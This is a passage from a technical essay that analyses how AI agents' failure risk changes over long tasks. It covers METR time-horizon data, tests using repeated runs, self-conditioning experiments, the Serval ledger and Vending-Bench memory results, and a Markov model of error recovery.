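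Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. They calculated that if runs were independent and each model's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Part of the excess comes from tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for a model being better or worse at a particular task than its general ability would suggest.

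Human time therefore leaves much of the variation in difficulty unexplained, even among software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts difficulty well overall. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls it "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. The differences between kinds of work are larger. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. An operator whose agent does both would pool hazards that differ by far more than the factor of ten in the two-group example.

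These differences also affect the 80% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which is separate from the study of failed coding runs by Zhao and colleagues, summarises an analysis by Jonas Moss (2026). Moss let each task be harder or easier than its human time would suggest. An 80% horizon can then mean the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. Moss found that the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten.

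For example, suppose a third of the tasks at each length are average, a third are easier, and a third are harder. The odds of success on the easier tasks are 20 times those on the average tasks, and the odds on the harder tasks are a twentieth of those on the average tasks.

| Success on an average task | On an easier task | On a harder task | On a task picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
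| 80% | 99% | 17% | 65% |

At a 50% success rate, easier and harder tasks offset each other in the average. At 80%, the success rate on easier tasks can't rise much further, so the harder tasks pull the average down. If the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles, the agent's 80% horizon on random tasks is about a quarter of its 80% horizon on tasks of average difficulty. METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, so its 80% horizon is closer to the random-task figure, which is also more useful to an operator who can't tell in advance which tasks will be hard.

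### What a horizon curve leaves open

Zhao worked out how much a horizon curve can show about the hazard within a task. In the model, a task with frailty Z has the cumulative hazard

H(t) = Z × (t/s)^k

where s sets the scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task, so a k above 1 means a rising hazard. The frailties can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks.

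Differences in frailty can only make the pooled curve flatter than the curves of individual tasks. The pooled curve therefore sets a lower limit on k and no upper limit. A Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k of at least κ, and a log-logistic curve with slope β from any k of at least β. For example, a κ of 0.6 could arise in these ways:

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Differences between tasks of the same length |
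|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | None |
| 1 | Constant | Large |
| 2 | Rises | Very large |

Testing more tasks would make the estimate of κ more precise but couldn't show which row is correct. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, and the Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a κ of 0.53.

A steep curve is more informative, because if β is above 1, k must be too, and within this model the hazard then rises during a task. β is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, exceed that threshold by much less than the margin of error. For GPT-5, the result depends on the set of tasks. Zhao estimates a β of 1.11 in METR's older data release, which implies a rising hazard, and 0.79 in the newer one, which is compatible with a rising, constant or falling hazard.

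### Two runs of the same task

Running a task more than once provides the missing information, because two runs of one task share its frailty. In the two-group example, an agent completes a one-hour sturdy task 90.5% of the time and a one-hour fragile task 36.8% of the time. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

(0.905² + 0.368²) / 2 = 0.48

One run of a two-hour task gives the same result, 0.48, because doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success when the hazard is constant. If all the tasks were equally risky, with the same 64% chance of success at one hour, two runs would both succeed only 40% of the time.

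The comparison works because a second run doubles the cumulative hazard the agent must survive. If the hazard is constant, a single run of twice the length also doubles it. A rising hazard requires less extra time to double the total, and a falling hazard requires more. In Zhao's model, the length has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/k).

| Hazard during a task | k | 1/k | Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of |
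|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.5 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rises | 2 | 0.5 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Rises faster | 4 | 0.25 | 1 hour 11 minutes |

Zhao reports results as 1/k. A value above 1 means the hazard falls during a task, and a value below 1 means it rises.

As a rough check based on METR's description of GPT-5, suppose it always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest. One run then succeeds 50% of the time, and two runs of the same task both succeed 42% of the time. With a constant hazard and the β of 0.79 that Zhao estimates for GPT-5 in the newer release, both runs would succeed 37% of the time. The higher agreement corresponds to a 1/k of about 0.6, which suggests a rising hazard. This is only an illustration, because the thirds are approximate and "always" covers only a few runs.

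### What the repeated runs show

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public data releases. The older has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. For each task with at least two runs, Zhao counted pairs of runs to estimate the chance that two runs would both succeed. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, for example, both runs succeed in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, or 40%. To get 95% intervals, Zhao repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamplings of the task families.

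Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs give no clear evidence that any model's hazard falls within a task. They don't rule out a falling hazard either, because many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1.

The results go further for the strongest models, which Zhao defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Five models in the older release and ten in the newer one meet this threshold. The next table covers the older release and uses only pairs of runs that METR started in separate batches.

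| Model | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 | 2.7 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 | 4.1 |

All five intervals lie below 1. Under the estimate for GPT-5, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is about the same as the chance that one run of a 74-minute task succeeds. If the hazard were constant, it would match the chance of success on a two-hour task instead. The five models attempted many of the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

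This result doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. If the average hazard up to time t never rises as t increases, doubling the time can at most double the cumulative hazard. One run would then have to be at least twice as long to be as hard as two runs of the original length. An interval below 1 contradicts that, though the hazard could still fall during part of a task. But the result does depend on the pooled curve being log-logistic. When Zhao allowed any falling shape, the intervals became too wide to draw a conclusion.

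The results for the newer release are less clear. The table below shows how many of the strong models that Zhao could analyse have an interval entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

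Using fewer tasks widens the intervals and also changes the estimates. Across all models in the newer release, the median 1/k is 0.66 for the full set of tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. The full set gives a stronger sign of a rising hazard than either part alone.

Mixing tasks that humans were timed on with tasks whose times were estimated could produce this. METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks and uses estimates instead. If the tasks with estimated times are also harder than timed tasks of the same recorded length, success will drop faster with length in the full set than in either part. A steeper curve makes the gap between one run and two look like a smaller difference in length, which lowers 1/k. Zhao lists both the mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but could not establish either.

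### What could distort the test

Zhao calculated how much 1/k would change in artificial examples if the assumptions failed.

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one task succeed or fail independently | If their results tend to agree for other reasons, 1/k is too low | 0.5 becomes 0.37 |
| Human times are accurate | Random timing errors make 1/k too high | Rises by 6% or 11% |
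| The mix of task types is the same at every length | 1/k can be too high or too low | 0.5 becomes 0.70 or 0.32 |
| METR did not choose which tasks to rerun by difficulty and length together | 1/k can be wrong, and it is too high in both examples | 1 becomes 1.14 or 1.73 |
| The analyst keeps tasks that every model or no model solves | Dropping them usually biases the result | 1 becomes 1.69 |

The independence of runs matters most for the claim that the hazard rises, because dependence between runs would make the hazard appear to rise even if it didn't. Runs that METR starts together may share a broken server. If they all fail for that reason, their outcomes will agree more often than the task's frailty can explain. Zhao therefore compared runs from separate batches, defined as groups of runs whose start times were at least an hour apart.

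Runs from the same batch did not agree noticeably more often than runs from different batches. But in simulations with a moderate extra correlation of 0.1 within batches, this comparison detected the correlation only 5% to 13% of the time. Even with separate batches, a shared fault can still affect all of them, such as a broken task that fails every agent.

Timing errors threaten the finding less, because they would usually hide a rising hazard. When Zhao corrected for them using METR's estimates of their size, the median 1/k for strong models fell from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer one. Zhao treats this correction as exploratory. It assumes that the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones. If the true times scatter around the recorded ones instead, the errors cause no bias, and the correction lowers 1/k too much.

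### The prefix assumption

Even if every statistical assumption holds, a k above 1 only describes how the risk of failure grows from short tasks to long ones. Applying it to time within a task requires the prefix assumption that a task of length t behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data because each task appears at only one length.

Success on short tasks is an uncertain guide to the early part of a long one, because METR doesn't build its long tasks by joining short ones together. Nguyen and Fithian give looking up a fact on Google as an example of a four-minute task. An agent can fail that task outright, but in the first four minutes of an eight-hour project it may only be reading the instructions. METR's typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone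 who knows what has already been tried.

Without the prefix assumption, there is another explanation for a k above 1. The difficulty of a task for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.5% risk of failure per action and needs 50 actions for a one-hour task. If difficulty grew in proportion to human time, a two-hour task would need 100 actions. But suppose it needs 200:

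| Human time | Actions needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 78% |
| 2 hours | 200 | 37% |
| 4 hours | 800 | 2% |

The cumulative hazard quadruples each time the human time doubles, so k is 2 in human time, even though the 200th action is no riskier than the first. The earlier section described the same change of clock, using days instead of human time.

The two explanations have different consequences for an operator. If risk rises during a run, an agent that has worked for ten hours is more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one doing the same work. If long tasks are harder than their human times suggest, how long the agent has been running doesn't affect its risk of failure, and the operator should worry about which tasks the agent gets.

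Zhao proposes testing one task at several lengths. An agent could build the same piece of software in repeated runs, with checks at the points a person would reach after one, two, four and eight hours. These checks would show how the risk of failure changes within one task, but they would not separate the effect of the agent's age from the difficulty of the later work, since both increase together. To separate the two, the experimenter could also give new agents a correct half-finished project and compare them with agents that had completed the first half correctly themselves. A higher failure rate among the older agents would suggest that the cause is age or what they had accumulated in their context.

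### Luck within one task

Runs of the same task can also differ. An agent managing a shop may happen to find a cheap supplier in the first week of one run and commit to an expensive one in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs diverge early. The difference carries through the rest of the run because the model bases each new step on the text it has already produced.

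Suppose there is only one kind of task, and luck in the first few minutes determines each run's hazard. Half of the runs start well and have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and the other half start badly and have a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.36 per hour over the first hour, as it did with two kinds of task, but two runs of the same task can now have different hazards.

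| Source of the difference | One run of a one-hour task succeeds | Two runs of the same task both succeed | 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy and fragile tasks | 64% | 48% | 1 |
| Good and bad starts on one task | 64% | 40% | 1.5 |

Luck is independent between runs, so the chance that both succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 40%. A single run has the same chance on a task of 2 hours 51 minutes, which gives a 1/k of 1.5. Zhao's test can therefore separate differences between tasks from a falling hazard, but differences in luck between runs still look like a falling hazard. The estimates of 1/k for the strongest models were well below 1, so if early luck affects METR's tasks, something else outweighs it.

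This kind of falling hazard is real for some purposes. An operator who can't see how a run started is right to expect a three-hour-old run to be safer than a new one. But no run becomes safer by continuing, so an operator who can see that a run started badly should expect a hazard of 1 per hour for as long as the run lasts.

An experimenter can test whether early luck or a real change explains a falling hazard by copying runs partway through. Suppose 20 runs are still working after an hour. The experimenter saves each agent's context, files and environment, and starts ten continuations from each saved state, all of which share that run's early decisions. If luck alone explains the fall, continuations of a run that started badly will fail at about 1 per hour and those of a run that started well at about 0.1 per hour, and neither rate will change with time. If runs do become safer, the hazard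 will fall among continuations of the same run. New luck after the copying point could also cause such a fall, so the experimenter should copy the runs again later.

An experimenter who suspects a particular cause can assign it at random. Half of the runs could start with the cheap supplier and half with the expensive one, or half could have an error inserted into their early work. Zhao suggests adding such errors to the nested-prefix tests. Because the runs that get the error are chosen at random, any later difference between the two groups' average failure rates is due to the error and not to the kind of run that tends to make one.

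## Whether risk rises with run age and accumulated context

METR's data can't show how an agent's risk changes during a run, because they record only whether each attempt passed. Several researchers have instead given language models long series of small, similar steps and checked every answer, which lets them plot the error rate against the number of steps already taken.

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same throughout a run, so the model doesn't wear out. Given exactly the same text on day 1 and day 30, it would respond the same way, apart from random variation. Any effect of age must therefore come from something else that changes during the run. The context may grow longer or fill up with the model's own mistakes, the model may have more to keep track of, or the work may become harder.

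### What a fair test needs

A test of whether risk rises with run age needs steps that are equally difficult throughout. If step 300 is harder than step 3, a higher error rate at step 300 is not evidence of an age effect, because the added difficulty could explain it.

The experimenter also has to score each step separately from the ones before it. Suppose an agent updates a bank balance 30 times, with a constant 2% risk of a mistake at each update. If it never corrects its mistakes, every balance after the first mistake is wrong too. The share of correct balances then averages 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten, although the risk per step stays the same. To avoid this, the experimenter can check whether each new balance follows from the agent's previous one, even if that one was wrong, or can count only the first mistake in each run.

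Run age, context length and earlier errors normally increase together, because every step adds text and some steps add mistakes. Separating their effects requires an intervention, such as editing the errors out of the history or adding text without adding steps. Comparing long runs with short ones is not enough, because errors can themselves make a run longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

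### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, running each 100 times and requiring answers without any written reasoning.

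All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without an error fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share would take 69 turns to fall below half.

Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on. It stayed nearly perfect when models only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, but slowly declined when they had to add given numbers to a running total. The decline therefore seems to come from keeping the total up to date.

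Later additions are slightly harder because the total drifts away from zero and typically has three digits by turn 100. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing runs at the same turn.

### Self-conditioning

In that experiment, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, and differed mainly in their errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes once its own earlier mistakes are in its context. They suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

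Even with a fully correct history, the models in the main experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that context length itself reduces accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Greater size largely removed the effect of context length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier errors.

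Whether self-conditioning raises the hazard depends on the definition of failure. If a run fails at its first mistake, every run still going has no mistakes in its history, so self-conditioning can't affect the hazard. If failure means something larger than a single mistake, a run can accumulate small errors long before it fails. Suppose a run fails at its second error, and the risk of an error is 1% per step until the first one. If the risk of an error stays at 1% after that, the hazard of failure at step 51 is 0.3%. If the first error raises that risk to 5%, the hazard at step 51 is 0.9%.

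Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. These figures are weaker evidence than the edited histories, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be unable to do that part of the task rather than copying itself.

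### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3's thinking models, which were trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the harness removes old reasoning from the history, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

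*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that reasoning models become increasingly confident as they repeat the same text, which makes a loop harder to leave. The paper notes that this can be seen as a form of self-conditioning within a single piece of reasoning.

Long contexts can also affect these models when the models have made no errors. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant text in the context makes models reason more briefly and check their work less often. One experiment took reasoning that two models had produced with such text present and added an instruction to check everything again. When the irrelevant text was removed, both models reviewed the same reasoning for longer and gave better final answers.

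In the study by Sinha and colleagues, the best-known result for a newer model is that GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model received all the words at once and gave a single answer. The test therefore measures how long a calculation a model can do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and doesn't measure what happens over thousands of turns.

The hazard can also rise within a single reply. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on repetitive tasks of varying length, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. If every letter carried the same independent risk, success would fall exponentially with the length of the string. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task.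 The formula that fitted best on 14 of them has the same form as a Weibull survival curve with a shape parameter above 1.

This curve has the same ambiguity as METR's data, because each point comes from separate problems. The last letters of a string may be riskier than the first, or every letter of a long string may be riskier than every letter of a short one. Scoring the letters by position would show which is true.

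### Long sequences of tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had to compute a checksum through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which corresponds to an average risk of error of about 0.25% per call.

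Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced an answer, and nearly half stopped within the first 24 calls. Pooling all 105 runs would therefore show a hazard that starts high and then falls. But the 71 include abandoned development runs, and the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls when its earlier reasoning was not in its proper place in the context. That fall may only reflect a mixture of working and faulty set-ups, which is the frailty problem described in the previous section.

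A different pattern appeared later in the runs, where seven long runs jumped from round 39 of the checksum's 64 rounds to round 48. No successful run did this. The skipped rounds are the second half of one of the algorithm's four stages. A plot of failures by step would show a spike there, but its fixed position suggests that it comes from the structure of the task rather than the age of the run.

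### Serval's ledger

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored several abilities separately within the same run. The model received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code, two numbers and a random token. For every record, it had to write a running count of records processed, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a repeat instead of filling in the other fields. The model's answers, including any mistakes, stayed in its context.

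The main experiment used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, in 20 runs with different random seeds. Serval calculated a hazard for each ability by counting only each run's first error in that ability.

| Ability | First 200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Telling repeats from new records | 0.0019 per step | 0.011 per step |
| Writing the counter | No errors | No errors |

The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps. Errors in the code and the sum showed no clear trend, though Serval's intervals don't exclude a moderate rise. A second machine gave nearly the same results. Differences between runs can't explain the sixfold rise in the first row, because they can only make a pooled hazard fall.

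The rise is partly built into the design. A code can't reappear after 300 steps until step 300 at the earliest, so the hardest repeats come only late in the run. This table counts every error on the first machine:

| Record | First 200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after 5 or 40 steps | 7 of 120 missed | 4 of 100 missed |
| Repeat after 150 steps | None | 20 of 80 missed |
| Repeat after 300 steps | None | 8 of 80 missed |
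| New code | 1 of 3,860 called a repeat | 39 of 3,740 called a repeat |

When the early and late steps were equally difficult, the model missed no more repeats late than early. But even without the long-distance repeats, it made 43 late errors compared with eight early ones, nearly all because it began to mistake new codes for repeats.

One explanation for these false alarms is that the model has more old codes to confuse with a new one. It had seen about 100 codes on average during the first half and 300 during the second. If each old code were equally likely to cause a mix-up, false alarms would triple, from one to about three. There were 39 in the second half, so something else probably contributed, but Serval's design can't separate the effects of the number of codes, context length and number of steps because all three grew together.

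Self-conditioning could also have contributed, because a run could make mistakes in its sums before its first error with a repeat. Serval therefore repeated the calculation using only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The hazard still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on the first machine, and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the second. This suggests that the hazard can rise without earlier errors by the model, but there were only ten late errors across the two machines.

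After step 173, the hazard of a first error with a repeat was much lower for larger models: 0.013 per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion one and 0.0005 for the 32-billion one. The two larger models made so few of these errors that Serval could not determine whether their hazard rose, fell or stayed flat.

### Irrelevant text and the counter

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The counter, which had never failed before, failed in 20 of 20 runs on both machines. Once it was wrong, it rarely recovered, and on the second machine it was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. The block had no clear effect on the code or the sum.

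The amount of text alone does not explain this. Each block appeared only with the current record and then left the history, so at step 100 the typical prompt had grown by only 14%, from about 5,900 tokens to 6,700. Without the blocks, the prompt grew well past that length by step 400 and the counter never failed. More likely, the text disrupted a simple pattern by separating the model's last counter value from its next answer, although Serval did not establish the mechanism.

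Adding useful text, a list of the codes seen so far, also broke the counter in 20 of 20 runs, even though it cut errors with repeats by about three quarters on the second machine. An operator who adds reminders to every message could therefore improve one part of an agent's work and harm another, and a single overall error rate might not show this.

### Step count and context length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In three of the paper's four tasks, models tracked account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or edited a string. They received the same instructions in three ways. The slope in the table is the change in success each time the number of steps doubles.

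| Condition | What the model sees | Slope | Odds of success when steps double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | Fall by 36% |
| Shortened context | One instruction per turn, with only recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | Fall by 50% |
| Single prompt | All instructions at once | −0.40 | Fall by 33% |

Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because shortening the context made results worse. But shortening it also removed information that the model may have needed. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B did better with a shorter history in the running-sum task, where the last total is all the model needs from its history to continue. The two results are compatible if removing text helps when the agent no longer needs that text and hurts otherwise.

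Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But these averages include steps after a run's first error, and Mittal notes that models rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant, as in the bank balance example. Mittal's other main finding, that success fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, supports a constant hazard.

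The fourth task, in which a model had to follow a hidden chain of links by making its own tool calls, gives some sign of a rising hazard. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with chains of two and four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. If the hazard were constant, a 27% success rate at 16 links would imply only 52% at eight and 72% at four. However, each percentage appears to rest on about 15 attempts, and longer chains may be harder at every link, not just the later ones.

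The nine models include Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All are old and several are small, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current agents.

Mittal's projections do not follow from the stated formula. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a 42% chance of completing eight steps and a 24% chance of completing 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. A 42% chance at eight steps requires a reliability of 0.90 per step, and a 24% chance at 100 steps requires 0.986, so no single value can produce both.

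The projections may instead be averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities. If half the model-task combinations had a per-step reliability of 0.99 and half had 0.23, the average reliability would be 0.61 and the average chance of completing eight steps would be 46%. Nearly all of that success would come from the better half, so the projection would depend mostly on which models and tasks Mittal chose.

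### Memory in Vending-Bench

The running-sum, ledger and context-length tests used short, artificial steps. Vending-Bench tested agents on something closer to a job, though its steps are unequal and not scored individually. Backlund and Petersson compared the day a model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day sales stopped.

| Model | Memory full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
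| GPT-4o mini | Day 57 | Day 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 47 | Day 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context can't fully explain the breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, when its context was no longer growing. Across all nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

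The correlation is weak evidence because it depends on whether one model is included. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81. That model's average and lowest net worth are identical, as are its average and lowest sales, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even a high correlation would not show that full memory causes failure, because an agent that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its memory and to reach any other point in its work, including a breakdown.

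A full memory can also do harm because each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may lose a supplier's address or forget an order. A breakdown weeks after the memory filled up could come from information lost from the agent's context.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory size directly. They gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse, the opposite of Mittal's result. The vending agents could store notes in a database outside the context window, which may have made the text dropped from the window less important, but they did not use these tools noticeably more when their memory was small. Each size had only five runs, and the runs differed widely, so the result needs repeating on a stronger model.

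### Which causes have evidence

| Suspected cause | What experimenters changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Irrelevant text in the prompt, or the size of the memory | More text often did harm |
| The model's own errors | The share of wrong answers in the history | More errors lowered accuracy, except in Qwen3's thinking models |
| More items to remember | Nothing separately | False alarms rose late in Serval's runs |
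| Harder work late in the run | How long ago a repeated code had appeared | After step 200, 4% of recent repeats missed and 18% of distant ones |

The causal evidence is clearest for a model's own earlier errors, because Sinha and colleagues changed only the history and compared models at the same turn. Other experiments support this. When Serval raised the counter by ten in one earlier answer, all 20 runs carried the wrong value forward. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models often wrote nearly the same program again after seeing their own failed attempt, and that starting over without seeing it usually worked at least as well.

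An agent that acts on the world also needs to know about its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' task had no environment, so an error existed only in the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks in which an earlier agent had already saved a wrong value. They edited the history, left the saved value unchanged, and measured the share of the next few values that the models got right. This share was 66% with a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length. Changing the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

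If self-conditioning were the only effect, a cleaner history should help. In this experiment, the cleaner history hid a problem that the agent still had to fix, and in 272 of the 319 starting points the wrong value was one of the scored values. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out self-conditioning in these models, but it shows that not knowing about an error can harm an agent with tools more than seeing it does.

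The evidence on context length is also causal, but the effect is less uniform. Extra text shortened the reasoning of thinking models and broke Serval's counter, while very large models kept an accurate running sum for 100 turns if their history was correct. The text's content and position seem to matter as much as its length. The only evidence that the number of stored items matters is the late rise in false alarms, which could have other causes. An experimenter could test this by comparing runs whose contexts are equally long but contain different numbers of codes.

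When work gets harder late in a run, the effect can look like ageing. Recent and distant repeats appeared in the same part of Serval's runs, so run age does not explain the gap between 4% and 18%. The shop in Vending-Bench may be harder to run in its sixth month than in its first week because the agent has more products, prices and suppliers to manage. Zhao's estimates from repeated runs suggest a rising hazard for some of METR's strongest models, but the rise could reflect harder work, longer contexts or accumulated errors.

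None of these experiments followed a leading 2026 model through hundreds of turns while scoring each step. The nearest evidence is that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 kept using tools at a steady rate, but this does not show whether they made mistakes more often as the run went on. Finding out would require scoring each order, price and delivery.

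## Recovery, repeated failures and terminal failures

A survival curve follows each run only until its first failure, but agents often continue after it. Some notice the mistake and undo it, while others make several more mistakes or reach a state from which they never recover. A single failure time per run can't distinguish these cases.

One Vending-Bench run shows the difficulty. At message 245, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared that its business had failed and that it could not continue. For hundreds of messages, it answered the automatic reminders without doing useful work. At message 970 it begged for something to do, and by message 1,002 it was narrating its idleness as a third-person story. At message 1,081 it noticed from the date of an email that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It then had the machine restocked and made some sales. Backlund and Petersson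 report that agents rarely recovered from such breakdowns.

An analyst who treats the end of useful work as failure would record a failure at message 245 and miss the later sales. With a limit of 1,000 messages, the same run would have looked like a permanent failure. Simulated time stops while an agent calls no tools, so the 836-message pause probably cost little in fees. An agent that had spent those messages skipping from day to day would have run out of money before it could recover.

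### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues show why recovery matters using the simplest model that includes it, in which a run is sound, contaminated or failed. Every run starts sound. At each step, a sound run has a chance q of making an error, which contaminates it. At each later step, a contaminated run recovers with chance r, fails permanently with chance b, or stays contaminated. The model is a Markov chain, so the chances for the next step depend only on the current state.

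The mean number of steps to failure follows from counting the spells of contamination. Each spell ends in failure with probability b/(r + b), so a run goes through (r + b)/b spells on average. Before each one the run is sound for an average of 1/q steps, and the spell itself lasts an average of 1/(r + b) steps. Multiplying gives

(r + b)/b × (1/q + 1/(r + b)) = (r + b)/(bq) + 1/b

The first term is the time the run spends in the sound state, and the second is the time it spends contaminated. The second term doesn't contain r, so with b = 0.05, a run spends an average of 20 steps contaminated before it fails, however quickly it recovers from each error. Faster recovery spreads those 20 steps over more periods, with sound work in between.

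The table uses the illustrative values that Wang and colleagues chose, q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

| Recovery chance r | Mean steps to failure | Hazard at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 10 | Step 50 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 0 | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 0 | 0.15% | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 0.9 | 653 | 0 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

In every row the hazard starts at zero and climbs to a plateau, although q, r and b never change. A run can't fail at step 1 because it has to become contaminated first. After that, the hazard is b times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated, and this share grows until it levels off.

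Without recovery, the hazard climbs for more than 100 steps. The cumulative hazard quadruples between step 5 and step 10, as it would on a Weibull curve with k = 2. A contaminated run has the same 5% risk at step 80 as at step 8, but an analyst who had only the early steps might conclude that agents wear out. Hidden changes of state within a run can make a constant hazard appear to rise, just as hidden differences between tasks can make it appear to fall.

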